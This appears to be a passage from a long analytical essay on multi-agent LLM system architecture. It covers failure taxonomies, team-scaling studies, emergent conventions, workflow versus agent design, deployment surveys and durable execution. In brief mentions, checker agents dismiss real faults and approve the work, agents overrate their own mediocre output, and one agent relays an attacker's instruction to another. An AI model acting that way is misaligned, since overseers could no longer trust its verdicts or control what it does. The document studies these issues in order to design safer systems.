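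Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a bigger panel of reviewers may be no safer than the pair of checks discussed earlier. Three reviewing agents that each miss 10% of wrong refunds will together miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same cases. If half of each agent's misses are cases that all three miss, and the rest are independent, about 5% get through, 50 times the independent figure.

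Using different models is the obvious remedy, but it may reduce quality somewhat. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 mixed teams on a web research task in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams whose agents worked as peers scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attributed largely to the stronger member. They measured success but not how much the models' errors overlapped, so a mixed panel of reviewers might still be worth having.

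Reviewers can lose whatever independence they had when they discuss their views with each other. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. It seems safer to have each reviewer record a verdict before it sees the others'.

### What 1,642 traces of failing teams contain

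The best-known catalogue of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and Pan (2025) describe building it by closely analysing 150 traces. They then used a language model to help label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. System design failures, such as agents disobeying the task specification or repeating steps, account for 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%, for example when one agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification. The remaining 23.5% are failures to check the result properly.

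The categories describe what went wrong in a trace, and nobody reran the agents separately to see whether the problem persisted, so the 32.3% can't be read as the share of emergent failures. An agent that ignores its input may do so whoever sent it, and a solo test would then show the fault. An error that passes down a chain as fact could count as a checking failure instead.

MAST also provides little information about shared data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the traces for one kind of clash between agents that use the same stored data and found none, probably because the traces record conversations and tool calls, while such clashes show up only in records of shared state. MAST doesn't cover teams whose agents belong to different companies either, since the agents in each system it draws on share an orchestrator and a workspace.

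Labelling by a language model probably misses some failures as well. *MASIF* (2026) used a model to find less obvious failures in 1,828 traces, more than half of them from MAST. Two people rechecked 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed. The models that ran MAST's tasks are also old, so MAST's failure rates are a poor guide to current systems, though its types of failure may stay relevant for longer.

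### When a team does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, asked how the arrangement of a team affects its results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinating agent divides the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with each other and settle on an answer.
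- **Hybrid:** a coordinator runs the team, but the agents can also talk to each other.

The researchers ran these arrangements on six benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which date from 2025. One model was withdrawn before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Each arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

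| Task | Single agent succeeds | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. They did badly in Minecraft, a building game, because each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Part of the loss came from the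 fixed computation budget, because messages between agents used computation that a single agent would have spent on the task. A company willing to pay for more computation might see smaller losses.

In the study, independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. This factor estimates the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, so 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams get 17 times as many tasks wrong. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor didn't significantly predict performance. Independent agents also exchange no messages, so the 17.2 figure can hardly reflect agents misleading one another.

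The rate of failures that only a team can have, such as misread messages or clashes over who does what, is more relevant to emergence. It was zero for independent teams, 1.8% for centralised, 3.2% for decentralised and 12.4% for hybrid. Teams with more channels between agents had more of these failures. But coordinators and debates also caught ordinary mistakes. Centralised teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

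The researchers suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The statistical evidence for this is mixed. When the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related, the term that expresses the rule is no longer significant. What remains is mainly the unsurprising finding that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do better on. Still, after Kim and Liu (2026) summarised the first 180 combinations in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, the team added two benchmarks, and the rule held in about 15 of 16 comparisons on them. If the rule applies to customer service, which none of the six benchmarks covers, the retailer's refund agent's success rate is already well above the level at which extra agents tend to stop helping.

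### Conventions that nobody chose

The clearest laboratory evidence of emergence comes from a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). The game was played in groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, a program picked two agents at random and gave both a list of ten letters, in shuffled order. Each agent chose a letter, and both gained 100 points if their choices matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their last five interactions, but the instructions didn't mention a wider group.

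Groups of agents settled on a single letter with each of the four models tested, and did so within 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. No agent aimed to create a group-wide convention, and none could see the group.

The researchers then offered only two letters, Q and M, and found that groups favoured one of them even though agents without memory chose evenly. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is not statistically different from an even split, but 56.3% of the time by the third interaction. Agents with more experience were more likely to play M, so newer agents encountered it more often, and the preference grew.

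The collective bias was already present in the single agent, but only in its response to certain histories, so a test with an empty memory couldn't find it. An agent that had failed twice, playing M and then Q, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have given the same figure for both. The collective bias is often described as one that no individual agent has, which slightly overstates the case. Ashery and colleagues write more carefully that it is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents".

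Later work supports this reading. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a follow-up, used eleven pairs of words and four models. The researchers recorded each model's choice probabilities once and gave them to simple simulated agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which reuses those probabilities, notes that the simulation closely reproduces the behaviour of groups of real models. An architect could therefore predict some emergent behaviour by testing single agents, provided the tests cover the situations the agents will face in a group.

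According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), in the follow-up the shared preference strengthened as groups grew, until every group that reached agreement picked the same word. In a small group, then, a convention emerges from the agents' interaction, but which word they settle on is partly luck. A pilot with ten agents could settle on a different habit from the full system of 1,000.

Critics objected that the models might only be repeating published experiments from their training data. The original team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), partly by pointing to early results on group size. Another worry is that the game rewards agents for matching, so agreement is unsurprising. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the rewards, and one name still became more common than the others in a group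 of 24 agents running GPT-4o.

In the most thorough retest, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026), agents played the game using 12 open-weight models, and conventions formed in 10 of them. Every agent initially saw the names in the same order, and the agents seemed to share a preference for certain names and barely negotiate. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Copies of a model therefore seem to start with similar preferences and then reach agreement by interacting. Those similar preferences are the same correlation that weakens a panel of identical reviewers.

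Bin Tareaf also found that the results depended heavily on how the character description was formatted. One model formed conventions in 90% of runs when its description was a sentence and in none when the same description was a table. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may be less sensitive to formatting.

In the original experiments, agents that always played one letter could overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that in groups that mixed models from seven families, the stronger model's convention took over. If the retailer buys three different models as reviewers and lets them read each other's verdicts, all three may adopt the strongest model's opinion.

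### The CASE framework's claim about groups

CASE (Control, Adaptive, Supervisory, Engineering) starts from the idea that companies are using one set of tools on four different problems. Telukunta and colleagues use control theory for the single agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics for human oversight, and engineering operations for the whole fleet.

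Their claim about groups is that assurance of single agents is "non-compositional", meaning that evidence about each agent doesn't add up to evidence about all of them together. They write the risk of a group as:

*R*(group) = Σ *R*ᵢ + Σ φ(*i*, *j*) + higher-order terms

Here *R*ᵢ is the risk from agent *i* alone, and φ(*i*, *j*) is the risk that agents *i* and *j* create by affecting each other. Solo tests measure only the first sum. For the refund and voucher agents, that sum is small and φ is £10,000 a day. The number of terms grows quickly as agents are added. Two agents form one pair, while ten form 45 pairs, or 1,013 groups when larger groups are counted too.

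The voucher case alone proves the claim. The formula adds less than it appears to, because any loss that solo tests miss goes into the later terms by definition, and φ is, by the paper's own account, hard to estimate in a live system. φ can also be negative, as when a reviewer catches the refund agent's mistakes and makes the pair safer than the refund agent alone.

Three studies are meant to show that the problem is real and neglected. The first examined 62 agent failures from public databases and reports. It classed 52 as mainly single-agent failures, 7 as mainly group failures, 2 as oversight failures and 1 as an operations failure. Group behaviour played a part in 27% of the failures when secondary causes are included.

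Neither figure for groups is reliable. Each incident was assigned to the earliest layer that could have stopped it, starting with the single agent. An incident that either a better agent or a barrier between agents would have prevented therefore counts as single-agent, which lowers the group figure. But the group category also includes a malicious instruction that one agent relayed to another, which is not unplanned behaviour because an attacker intended it.

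The classification of incidents is fairly fragile. A language model classified them twice, from two differently worded prompts, and the first author settled the disagreements. Agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a model from another provider, agreement fell to 0.643, and settling those disagreements added 13 incidents the first process had left out, one of which the authors later removed. The authors admit that two prompts to the same model give correlated classifications, a problem they warn about in their framework.

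The second study checked the documentation of 22 tools for running agents against its own list of safeguards. Half the tools fully covered the single agent, but none fully covered group behaviour and three covered it partly. A tool with an undocumented feature would have scored too low, but strict marking seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide. This is the most convincing of the three results.

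The third study scored 35 companies' publicly described deployments, and all of them fell in the lowest of five bands. The scoring method nearly guarantees this result, because the overall score is 0.6 times the weakest layer plus 0.4 times the average, and a layer with no public evidence gets zero. A deployment with zero on the groups layer would need to average 0.83 out of 1 on the other three layers to leave the bottom band. Companies rarely publish how they monitor interactions between agents, so the score can't distinguish those that don't monitor them from those that don't publish how they do it. The sample also includes systems described only as multi-agent or tool-using, so some may be single agents with no interactions to govern.

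The authors report that two of their predictions failed. They had expected more incidents to be mainly about groups or oversight, and oversight to be the weakest layer. Tools for watching interactions do appear to be scarce, but how much harm results is still unknown.

### Emergent, or just badly designed?

A sceptic could argue that behaviour called "emergent" is really the result of a design fault, and the evidence offers considerable support for this view. System design is the largest category of failures in MAST, and most of the incidents in CASE are single-agent failures. Cemri and Pan report that two redesigns improved results by 9.4% and 15.6% without changing the model. An instruction telling the agent to ignore replies to photograph requests would eliminate the voucher problem.

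This is mostly right about the cases on record, although systems that failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks would still fail often after gains of that size. It is also incomplete. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, cites earlier research on accidents that arose from interactions among controllers even though every component worked as designed.

But an emergent behaviour can also be a design fault, because "emergent" describes where the behaviour came from, not whether someone should have prevented it. The vouchers came from an interaction between two agents, and an architect who connected them without running them together should have to explain why. If customer service owns the refund agent and marketing owns the voucher agent, neither team is likely to test the pair. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design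 Patterns*, argue that every action of such a group must be traceable to a responsible party. When the behaviour results from connecting two agents, that party is most naturally whoever approved the connection.

The architect has to make sure someone keeps a list of which agents read what others write, including through shared notes and order records. Before adding a connection between agents, the team should test those agents running together. The test needs simulated customers who write back, because replayed messages from past customers can't answer a new request for a photograph. If one request in ten leads to a voucher, the team would almost certainly see it in 100 simulated cases.

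A rarer interaction that affects one request in 10,000 would happen about once a day at the retailer, yet a joint test of 2,000 requests would have an 82% chance of missing it. It would be unfair to blame the architect for failing to predict that interaction, but reasonable to ask why the limit on refunds per order didn't also count vouchers, and whether anyone could disconnect the two agents without shutting both down.

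## Dividing decisions between fixed code and the model

The most direct way to limit surprises is to leave the model fewer decisions, starting with what to do next. A programmer can specify the next step in advance, or the model can choose it during the run, and most designs mix the two. Milosevic and Rabhi catalogue 46 design patterns for agentic systems, but the seven in this table cover most of the range from fixed code to free choice by the model.

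| Pattern | What the model decides | What can still vary | Tasks that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | The content of individual steps | Labels, extracted facts, wording | Frequent tasks with known steps |
| Routing | Which set procedure to start | The procedure, and anything the model does inside it | Requests of a few distinct kinds |
| Plan, then execute | The whole sequence, before any of it runs | The plan | Tasks with foreseeable steps that differ from case to case |
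| Generator with checker | A draft, and whether it passes | The draft, the verdict, the number of rounds | Work that is easier to check than to do |
| Single agent with a step limit | Each next step, up to a maximum | The choice, order and number of actions | Short tasks where each result affects the next step |
| Supervisor with sub-agents | How to divide the work | The division, and every agent's actions | Work that splits into independent parts |
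| Open-ended agent | Steps, methods and when to stop | Nearly everything | Long exploratory work in an isolated copy with automatic tests |

### How each pattern works and fails

A fixed workflow needs an input of a known form, such as a message with an order number. The model might read the message and return one of four labels, and code then takes the branch for that label. If the label is wrong, the customer gets the wrong outcome even if every later step works correctly. The workflow also fails when a case needs a step that nobody wrote.

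In routing, one model call sorts each incoming request into a category, such as refunds, deliveries or complaints, and a separate procedure handles each category. If a request is misrouted, even a procedure that works correctly will address the wrong problem. It helps to give the router a "none of these" option that passes the request to staff, and to let each procedure send a request back.

When the model plans first, it receives the request and a list of tools, and writes out the full sequence of tool calls before any of them runs. Nowaczyk describes a version called ReWOO (Reasoning Without Observation), in which the plan contains placeholders for results that don't exist yet. Software makes the calls, fills in the placeholders, and calls the model once more to write the answer. This uses less computation than consulting the model after every step, and it lets code or a person inspect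 the plan before the system pays out any money. But the model plans before it sees any results. If the order lookup shows that someone has already refunded the kettle, the next step in the plan is still to pay, and only a policy check or a rule that forces a new plan will stop the payment.

In a generator-checker pattern, one model call drafts a response to a task, and another checks the draft against set criteria and either accepts it or returns it with comments. Fixed code alternates the two calls and limits the number of rounds. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) used this pattern to design equations for how materials deform. It didn't let the generating agent decide whether its work needed checking, because without a check, about one in ten of Claude Opus 4.7's proposals was physically invalid.

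But the checker can be too lenient. An engineer at Anthropic, writing in March 2026 about long coding tasks, found that agents rate their own work highly even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate checker was easier to make strict, but doing so took several rounds of tuning. In early runs it would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work.

The retailer's design is a single agent with a step limit. Such agents usually follow ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), in which the model writes out its reasoning before each tool call. The agent can respond to something unexpected in the order record, but it can also keep repeating steps without making progress. Nowaczyk therefore recommends limiting the number of steps and the use of each tool, and checking every action before it runs. A step limit controls cost and delay much better than harm, since a single call can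 issue a wrong refund.

Kim and colleagues tested a supervisor with sub-agents as their centralised team. Lines of authority are clear in this pattern, but the supervisor may divide the work badly or leave out a fact that a sub-agent needs. The centralised team's large gains in financial analysis and large losses in Minecraft suggest using this pattern only for work whose parts don't depend on each other.

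An open-ended agent gets a goal, broad tools and plenty of time, and may write its own orchestration. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes letting the model write a program that makes the tool calls and handles the logic between them. Only the program's output returns to the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 could filter its own tool results, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. But nobody can review the sequence of tool calls beforehand, because it is determined during the run. Such agents can also lose track of what they are doing on long tasks or stop too soon.

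### The refund agent, built twice

Almost any of these designs can handle the kettle case easily. A harder case comes from a man whose sister gave him a £70 coffee grinder for Christmas. The grinder was broken when he opened it, and he wrote to the retailer 41 days after delivery, quoting the order number from the gift slip. The retailer's policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery and doesn't mention gifts.

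As a fixed workflow, the refund system would run like this:

1. Code takes the order number from the contact form and looks up the order.
2. A model call reads the message and returns one of four labels: damaged, unwanted, not delivered or other.
3. Code applies the rule for that label. For damaged goods, it refuses if the delivery was more than 30 days ago or the customer has already had a refund. Otherwise it pays up to £100 and sends larger amounts to staff. Anything labelled "other" also goes to staff.
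4. A second model call writes a reply that explains the outcome.

The model will probably label the grinder "damaged", and the code will then refuse the refund because 41 is more than 30. The head of customer service might well have wanted an exception for a Christmas present, but she can find every such refusal with one database query, and the architect can identify the rule that caused them. Some variation remains, because on another run the word "gift" might lead the model to choose "other", which would send the case to a person.

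A programmer could add a branch for gifts, but exceptions combine. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the item was a gift or whether the customer paid partly by gift card, give 1,024 combinations, and nobody will write and test a rule for each.

The bounded agent receives the man's message, the text of the policy and the four tools. It looks up the order, and its limits then allow it to refuse because of the date, ask for a photograph, pass the case to staff or pay the £70. The payment would pass the policy check because it is under £100 and no more than the customer paid. But the money would go to the sister's card, which was used for the order, so the man would get nothing and his sister would learn that her present was broken.

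Each of these runs would leave a trace with a plausible reason in it. The limits don't catch the payment to the sister because they check the amount and the order, but not who is asking. The workflow's answer to the man is predictable but may be too harsh, and there is no way to predict whether the agent's would be better or worse.

A mixed design looks better than using fixed code or the model alone. Code would pay routine refunds and send any request that failed a check on date, amount or buyer to a bounded agent without the payment tool. The agent could ask the buyer for a photograph, ask whether they would like a replacement, and write a recommendation for staff. Its behaviour would still vary from run to run, but a person would see the case before any refund or replacement was issued.

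### What companies had deployed by late 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Berkeley, IBM and elsewhere, provides the best evidence on which designs companies choose. The study draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and 6 in pilots, and on 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main survey results use only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. The data date from April to November 2025.

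Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows. For example, one team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has freedom within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated sandbox with rigorous automated checks.

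In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Interviewees said they limited steps because the problems were complex, the model's planning was unpredictable and long runs were slow. Only 60 respondents answered this question, so the 68% figure has a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points from sampling alone.

The teams were cautious in other ways too. Fourteen of the 20 used off-the-shelf models without further training, partly because they would have to train again after each model upgrade. Seventeen wrote their own orchestration code instead of adopting a published framework. Upgrading a model could also break a workflow that depended on the old model's behaviour, so one team kept older models running alongside the new ones.

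Despite their caution, 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. In the survey, 74% of respondents had people check the agent's output, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules, with many using more than one method.

Most of the systems were also used in forgiving settings. Employees were the main users of 52% of them, and the interviewed teams said they often start inside the company because errors matter less there and experts are nearby. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Systems that served outside customers had particularly tight workflows, with fixed sequences of actions and compulsory approval at critical steps. The retailer's agent is fairly risky by that standard, because it deals with customers directly and pays out up to £100 without approval.

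Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that teams give up some capability in return for control, and achieve reliability through the design of the whole system. This fits what the teams reported, but the study doesn't show that structure made these projects succeed, because it selected systems that had reached users and didn't compare them with abandoned ones. The description of the best agents as "deliberately simple" in the plain-language summary of the conference version is unsupported, since nobody ranked the agents by quality. The researchers also acknowledge that most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas and that they probably drew a disproportionate share of survey respondents from their own professional networks.

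### Whether autonomy has grown since

The clearest growth is in coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed close to 45 seconds.

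New users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. The low step counts in the 2025 study might therefore understate how much freedom a closely watched agent can have, at least when its user is a programmer who can read the code it writes.

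Other businesses use agents less extensively in production. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports interviews at 12 companies and grades their production use on a scale up to level 5. Seven companies were at level 1, with assistants that generate or explain code. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review, and one, at level 3, ran a pipeline of several agents. None reported level 4 or 5.

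Surveys suggest that more companies are willing to give agents autonomy, but that human review is still common. According to PYMNTS (2026), the share of chief product officers at large companies who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. But a Dynatrace survey cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, and in a survey reported by PPC Land, only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval.

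The most recent figures suggest that companies are becoming more cautious. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that 75% of companies deploying autonomous agents in July 2026 let some changes go live on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Differences in who responded probably explain part of this 19-point drop in one month. None of these surveys repeats the 2025 question about steps, so it is unknown whether the 68% has changed.

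### Workflows and agents on the same tasks

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed workflow with a ReAct agent on 19 tasks, including medical calculations, tax rules and trip planning. Both used the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflow scored 0.64 on average, while the agent scored 0.56 and cost more than twice as much.

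The workflow did better on 12 of the tasks and the agent on 7. One of those 7 was the retail part of τ-bench, the task in the study most similar to the refund agent's. The agent scored 0.56 on it and the workflow 0.52, but the benchmark is small enough that this four-point gap could be chance.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the agent, because the researchers spent about six weeks building and refining workflows that contained their knowledge of how to do each task, but gave the agent only the tools and a default prompt. When they wrote better prompts for a single model call without tools, the average rose from 0.47 to 0.56, level with the agent, and much of the gain came from instructions that suggested a procedure. So a good part of the workflows' advantage may come from someone having worked out the procedure, whether or not code enforces it.

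A smaller comparison supports this. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested an agent on the same 12 tasks with brief instructions and with detailed ones that specified formats and file locations. The agent passed more checkpoints at a similar cost when given the detailed instructions, even though no code forced it to follow them.

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement, because both of its customer-service agents were given the full procedure. The first agent received it as one long prompt with every rule and tool, while the second received one step at a time with only the tools for that step. For the second agent, code checked the result of each tool call and chose the next step. For example, it moved a loan application forward only if the risk level was "acceptable".

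The test covered 703 simulated conversations in e-commerce, lending and telecommunications. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed a tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order. Otherwise its score was the share of details, such as a customer number, that the agent supplied correctly. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | Code selects the next step |
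|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

Enforcing the sequence in code made no difference to GPT-4o when everything worked, but it helped when something went wrong, because the agent with the long prompt often carried on without the missing input. Averaged across the three domains, the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 when code controlled the sequence, compared with 0.564 for GPT-4o without that control.

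These models date from 2024, and newer ones may stop more reliably when information is missing. The scoring also favours the enforced design, because any departure from the procedure counts as a failure. An agent that sensibly passed the broken coffee grinder to staff would score zero if the procedure required a refusal. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which already uses the winning design to handle more than 6,000 calls a day for its clients.

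*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an agent with a scripted program that classified medical exams in a hospital. The script was right 98.90% of the time and the agent 96.49%. In a repeat test on the same patients, the agent's accuracy shifted by 3.51 percentage points, much more than the script's, although the researchers had expected the agent's flexibility to make it more consistent. Both were equally good at completing the steps in the hospital's web portal, so in this setting the agent's freedom added variation without getting more work done.

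### Will better models make the structure unnecessary?

Nowaczyk argues that reliability is chiefly a property of the architecture, and he bases this on three mechanisms. Separate components keep a fault from spreading, strict interfaces reject badly formed or unauthorised actions, and supervising loops stop a run that has gone wrong. He also defines reliability broadly, to include staying within safety and cost limits and failing in ways that people can contain and recover from. On that definition, architecture is bound to matter a great deal, because even a nearly perfect model needs something outside it to record what it did and cut off its access.

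The opposing view is that most of this work will not last. Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, predicts that almost all of it will "dissolve into the next generation of models", and that teams who treat it as permanent will spend a year removing it. Raykar (2025) argues that complicated workflows and roles may get in the way of models that can now reason and learn from feedback. He cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge. Martin (2025) takes the milder position that teams should add the structure today's models need and remove it once it holds them back.

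Anthropic's coding experiments support the milder version. The engineer's original design had to restart Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fresh context and a written handover, because the model tended to wrap up work early as its context filled. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so he removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, he also removed a rule that split the work into short stages. After a first attempt to remove most of the structure at once made the results worse, he removed one component at a time. He kept the planner because the agent built less ambitious applications without it. The checker remained useful only for work near the limit of what the model could do alone. This evidence is one person's judgement of a small number of builds, but it is unusually specific about what became redundant and when.

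*ReCreate* (2026) argues against hand-built structure on different grounds. It compares five coding agents that all used GPT-4o but had different prompts, workflows and tools. On 300 software problems, the best agent solved 147 and the five together solved 184. *ReCreate* concludes that each human design had limited what the model could do. Some of the 37 extra solutions may be due to chance, because five runs of a single agent would also solve more problems between them than one run does.

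*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three designs: a ReAct agent, a team with a planner and a rater, and a planner followed by an executor. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from structure. This contradicted the prediction registered in advance, that the strongest models would gain least because better models make structure unnecessary. The team's advantage over ReAct didn't extend to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the benefit depended more on the model's family than on its ability. An architect who changes provider can't assume that the old design will still help.

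*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that a small change to its instructions helped even GPT-5.6-sol. The change raised average scores in all four configurations of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test. It made little difference to command-line tasks and used more computation. The researchers accept that stronger models may eventually devise such procedures themselves.

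Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of structure as one. The things Lee expects to disappear include methods for shortening the model's context, which make up for a weakness, and lists of the tools an agent may call, which restrict its authority. Better models could well make the shortening methods unnecessary, but the retailer would still want a £100 threshold, because the head of customer service wants a person to decide large refunds and a dishonest customer can mislead even a capable agent.

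When the provider releases a new model, the architect can therefore rerun the tests without one piece of supporting structure, such as the step that sorts messages into four labels, while keeping the payment limits. The tests should include tool failures and customers who forget their order numbers. GPT-4o did equally well with and without enforced steps when everything worked, so testing only those cases would have suggested that the retailer could safely remove the steps.

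## The orchestration layer: state, retries, replay and recovery

The code that enforced each step when GPT-4o's tools failed was ordinary software, which can treat a model's reply as data. Once the orchestration layer has saved the reply, later steps can be deterministic, because the same saved tool call goes through the same policy check and produces the same payment request. Only the calls to the model or a tool are then unpredictable.

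Saved replies matter most when something breaks. Even if server crashes interrupt only one case in 10,000, they affect one of the retailer's customers every day.

### Continuing after a crash without asking the model again

The standard method is durable execution. In the kettle case it works like this:

1. The orchestration layer saves the customer's message and opens the case.
2. It calls the model, which returns a tool call to look up the order. It saves this reply before acting on it.
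3. It looks up the order and saves the result: one kettle, £40, no earlier refund.
4. It calls the model again and saves the reply, a tool call for a £40 refund.
5. The policy check allows the refund, the payment service pays it, and the orchestration layer saves the confirmation.
6. The server crashes before the model can write to the customer.
7. Another server runs the same code from the beginning. At every call that already has a saved result, the code reads that result and contacts neither the model nor the payment service. This is replay.
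8. The third model call has no saved result, so from here the calls are real again. The model writes the reply and the case closes.

Without the saved replies, the new server would have to restart the case, and this time the model might ask for a photograph of a kettle the retailer had already refunded.

Temporal, a widely used orchestration product, builds this in by dividing a program into two parts. Workflow code determines the order of events, and "activities" do anything that touches the outside world, such as calling a model or querying a database. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order through a crash. Temporal's server keeps a log of the program's requests and their results. When the process running the program crashes, the server waits for a timeout (10 seconds by default) and schedules the work again. The workflow code then reruns from the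 start, and Temporal compares each request with the log. If they match, the code gets the stored result and the activity doesn't run again.

This works only if the workflow code is deterministic. In another of Temporal's examples, a reporting program draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is 50 or more. The original run drew 84 and started a timer. The replay drew 14 and skipped the timer, so its next request didn't match the log and the replay could not continue. A developer can cause the same problem by reordering the steps while old cases are still open. The model's output can vary without breaking replay, because model calls are activities and the log holds their results. Mistral AI documents the same method for its workflow product.

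In LangGraph, an agent-building framework from the company LangChain, a component called a checkpointer saves the state of each run under an identifier. LangChain's *Durable execution* warns that a resumed run goes back to the start of the node (one unit of work in the program) where it stopped, rather than continuing from the same line of code. If a node pays the refund and then writes to the customer, and the run crashes during the second step, the resumed run could pay the refund again. LangChain therefore tells developers to wrap each such operation in a "task", whose saved result LangGraph can read back.

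Developers also choose when LangGraph saves:

- **Exit** mode saves only when the run ends or pauses. It is the fastest, but a run can't recover from a crash in the middle.
- **Async** mode saves while the next step is running, with a small risk of losing a checkpoint in a crash.
- **Sync** mode saves before the next step starts, which slows the run somewhat.

For an agent that pays refunds, sync mode is probably worth the delay.

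Agent frameworks don't always resume interrupted work as their documentation promises. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks by interrupting small programs and counting how often each action took place. The main tests used no language model, so model variation couldn't affect the counts. LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat finished tasks after a planned pause. After a crash, it repeated them even when their results were already saved, contrary to its documentation. CrewAI also repeated completed work that its documentation promises to skip. No two of the five frameworks behaved alike.

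Khan then had several processes resume the same LangGraph run at once, as might happen if two servers both received a manager's approval. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action every time, so one approval for a £400 refund could lead to two payments. These results apply to particular versions, Khan has built his own repair, and the five frameworks didn't include Temporal. Still, the results are a good reason for the retailer to kill its test server in the middle of a refund and count the payments.

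### The refund that pays twice

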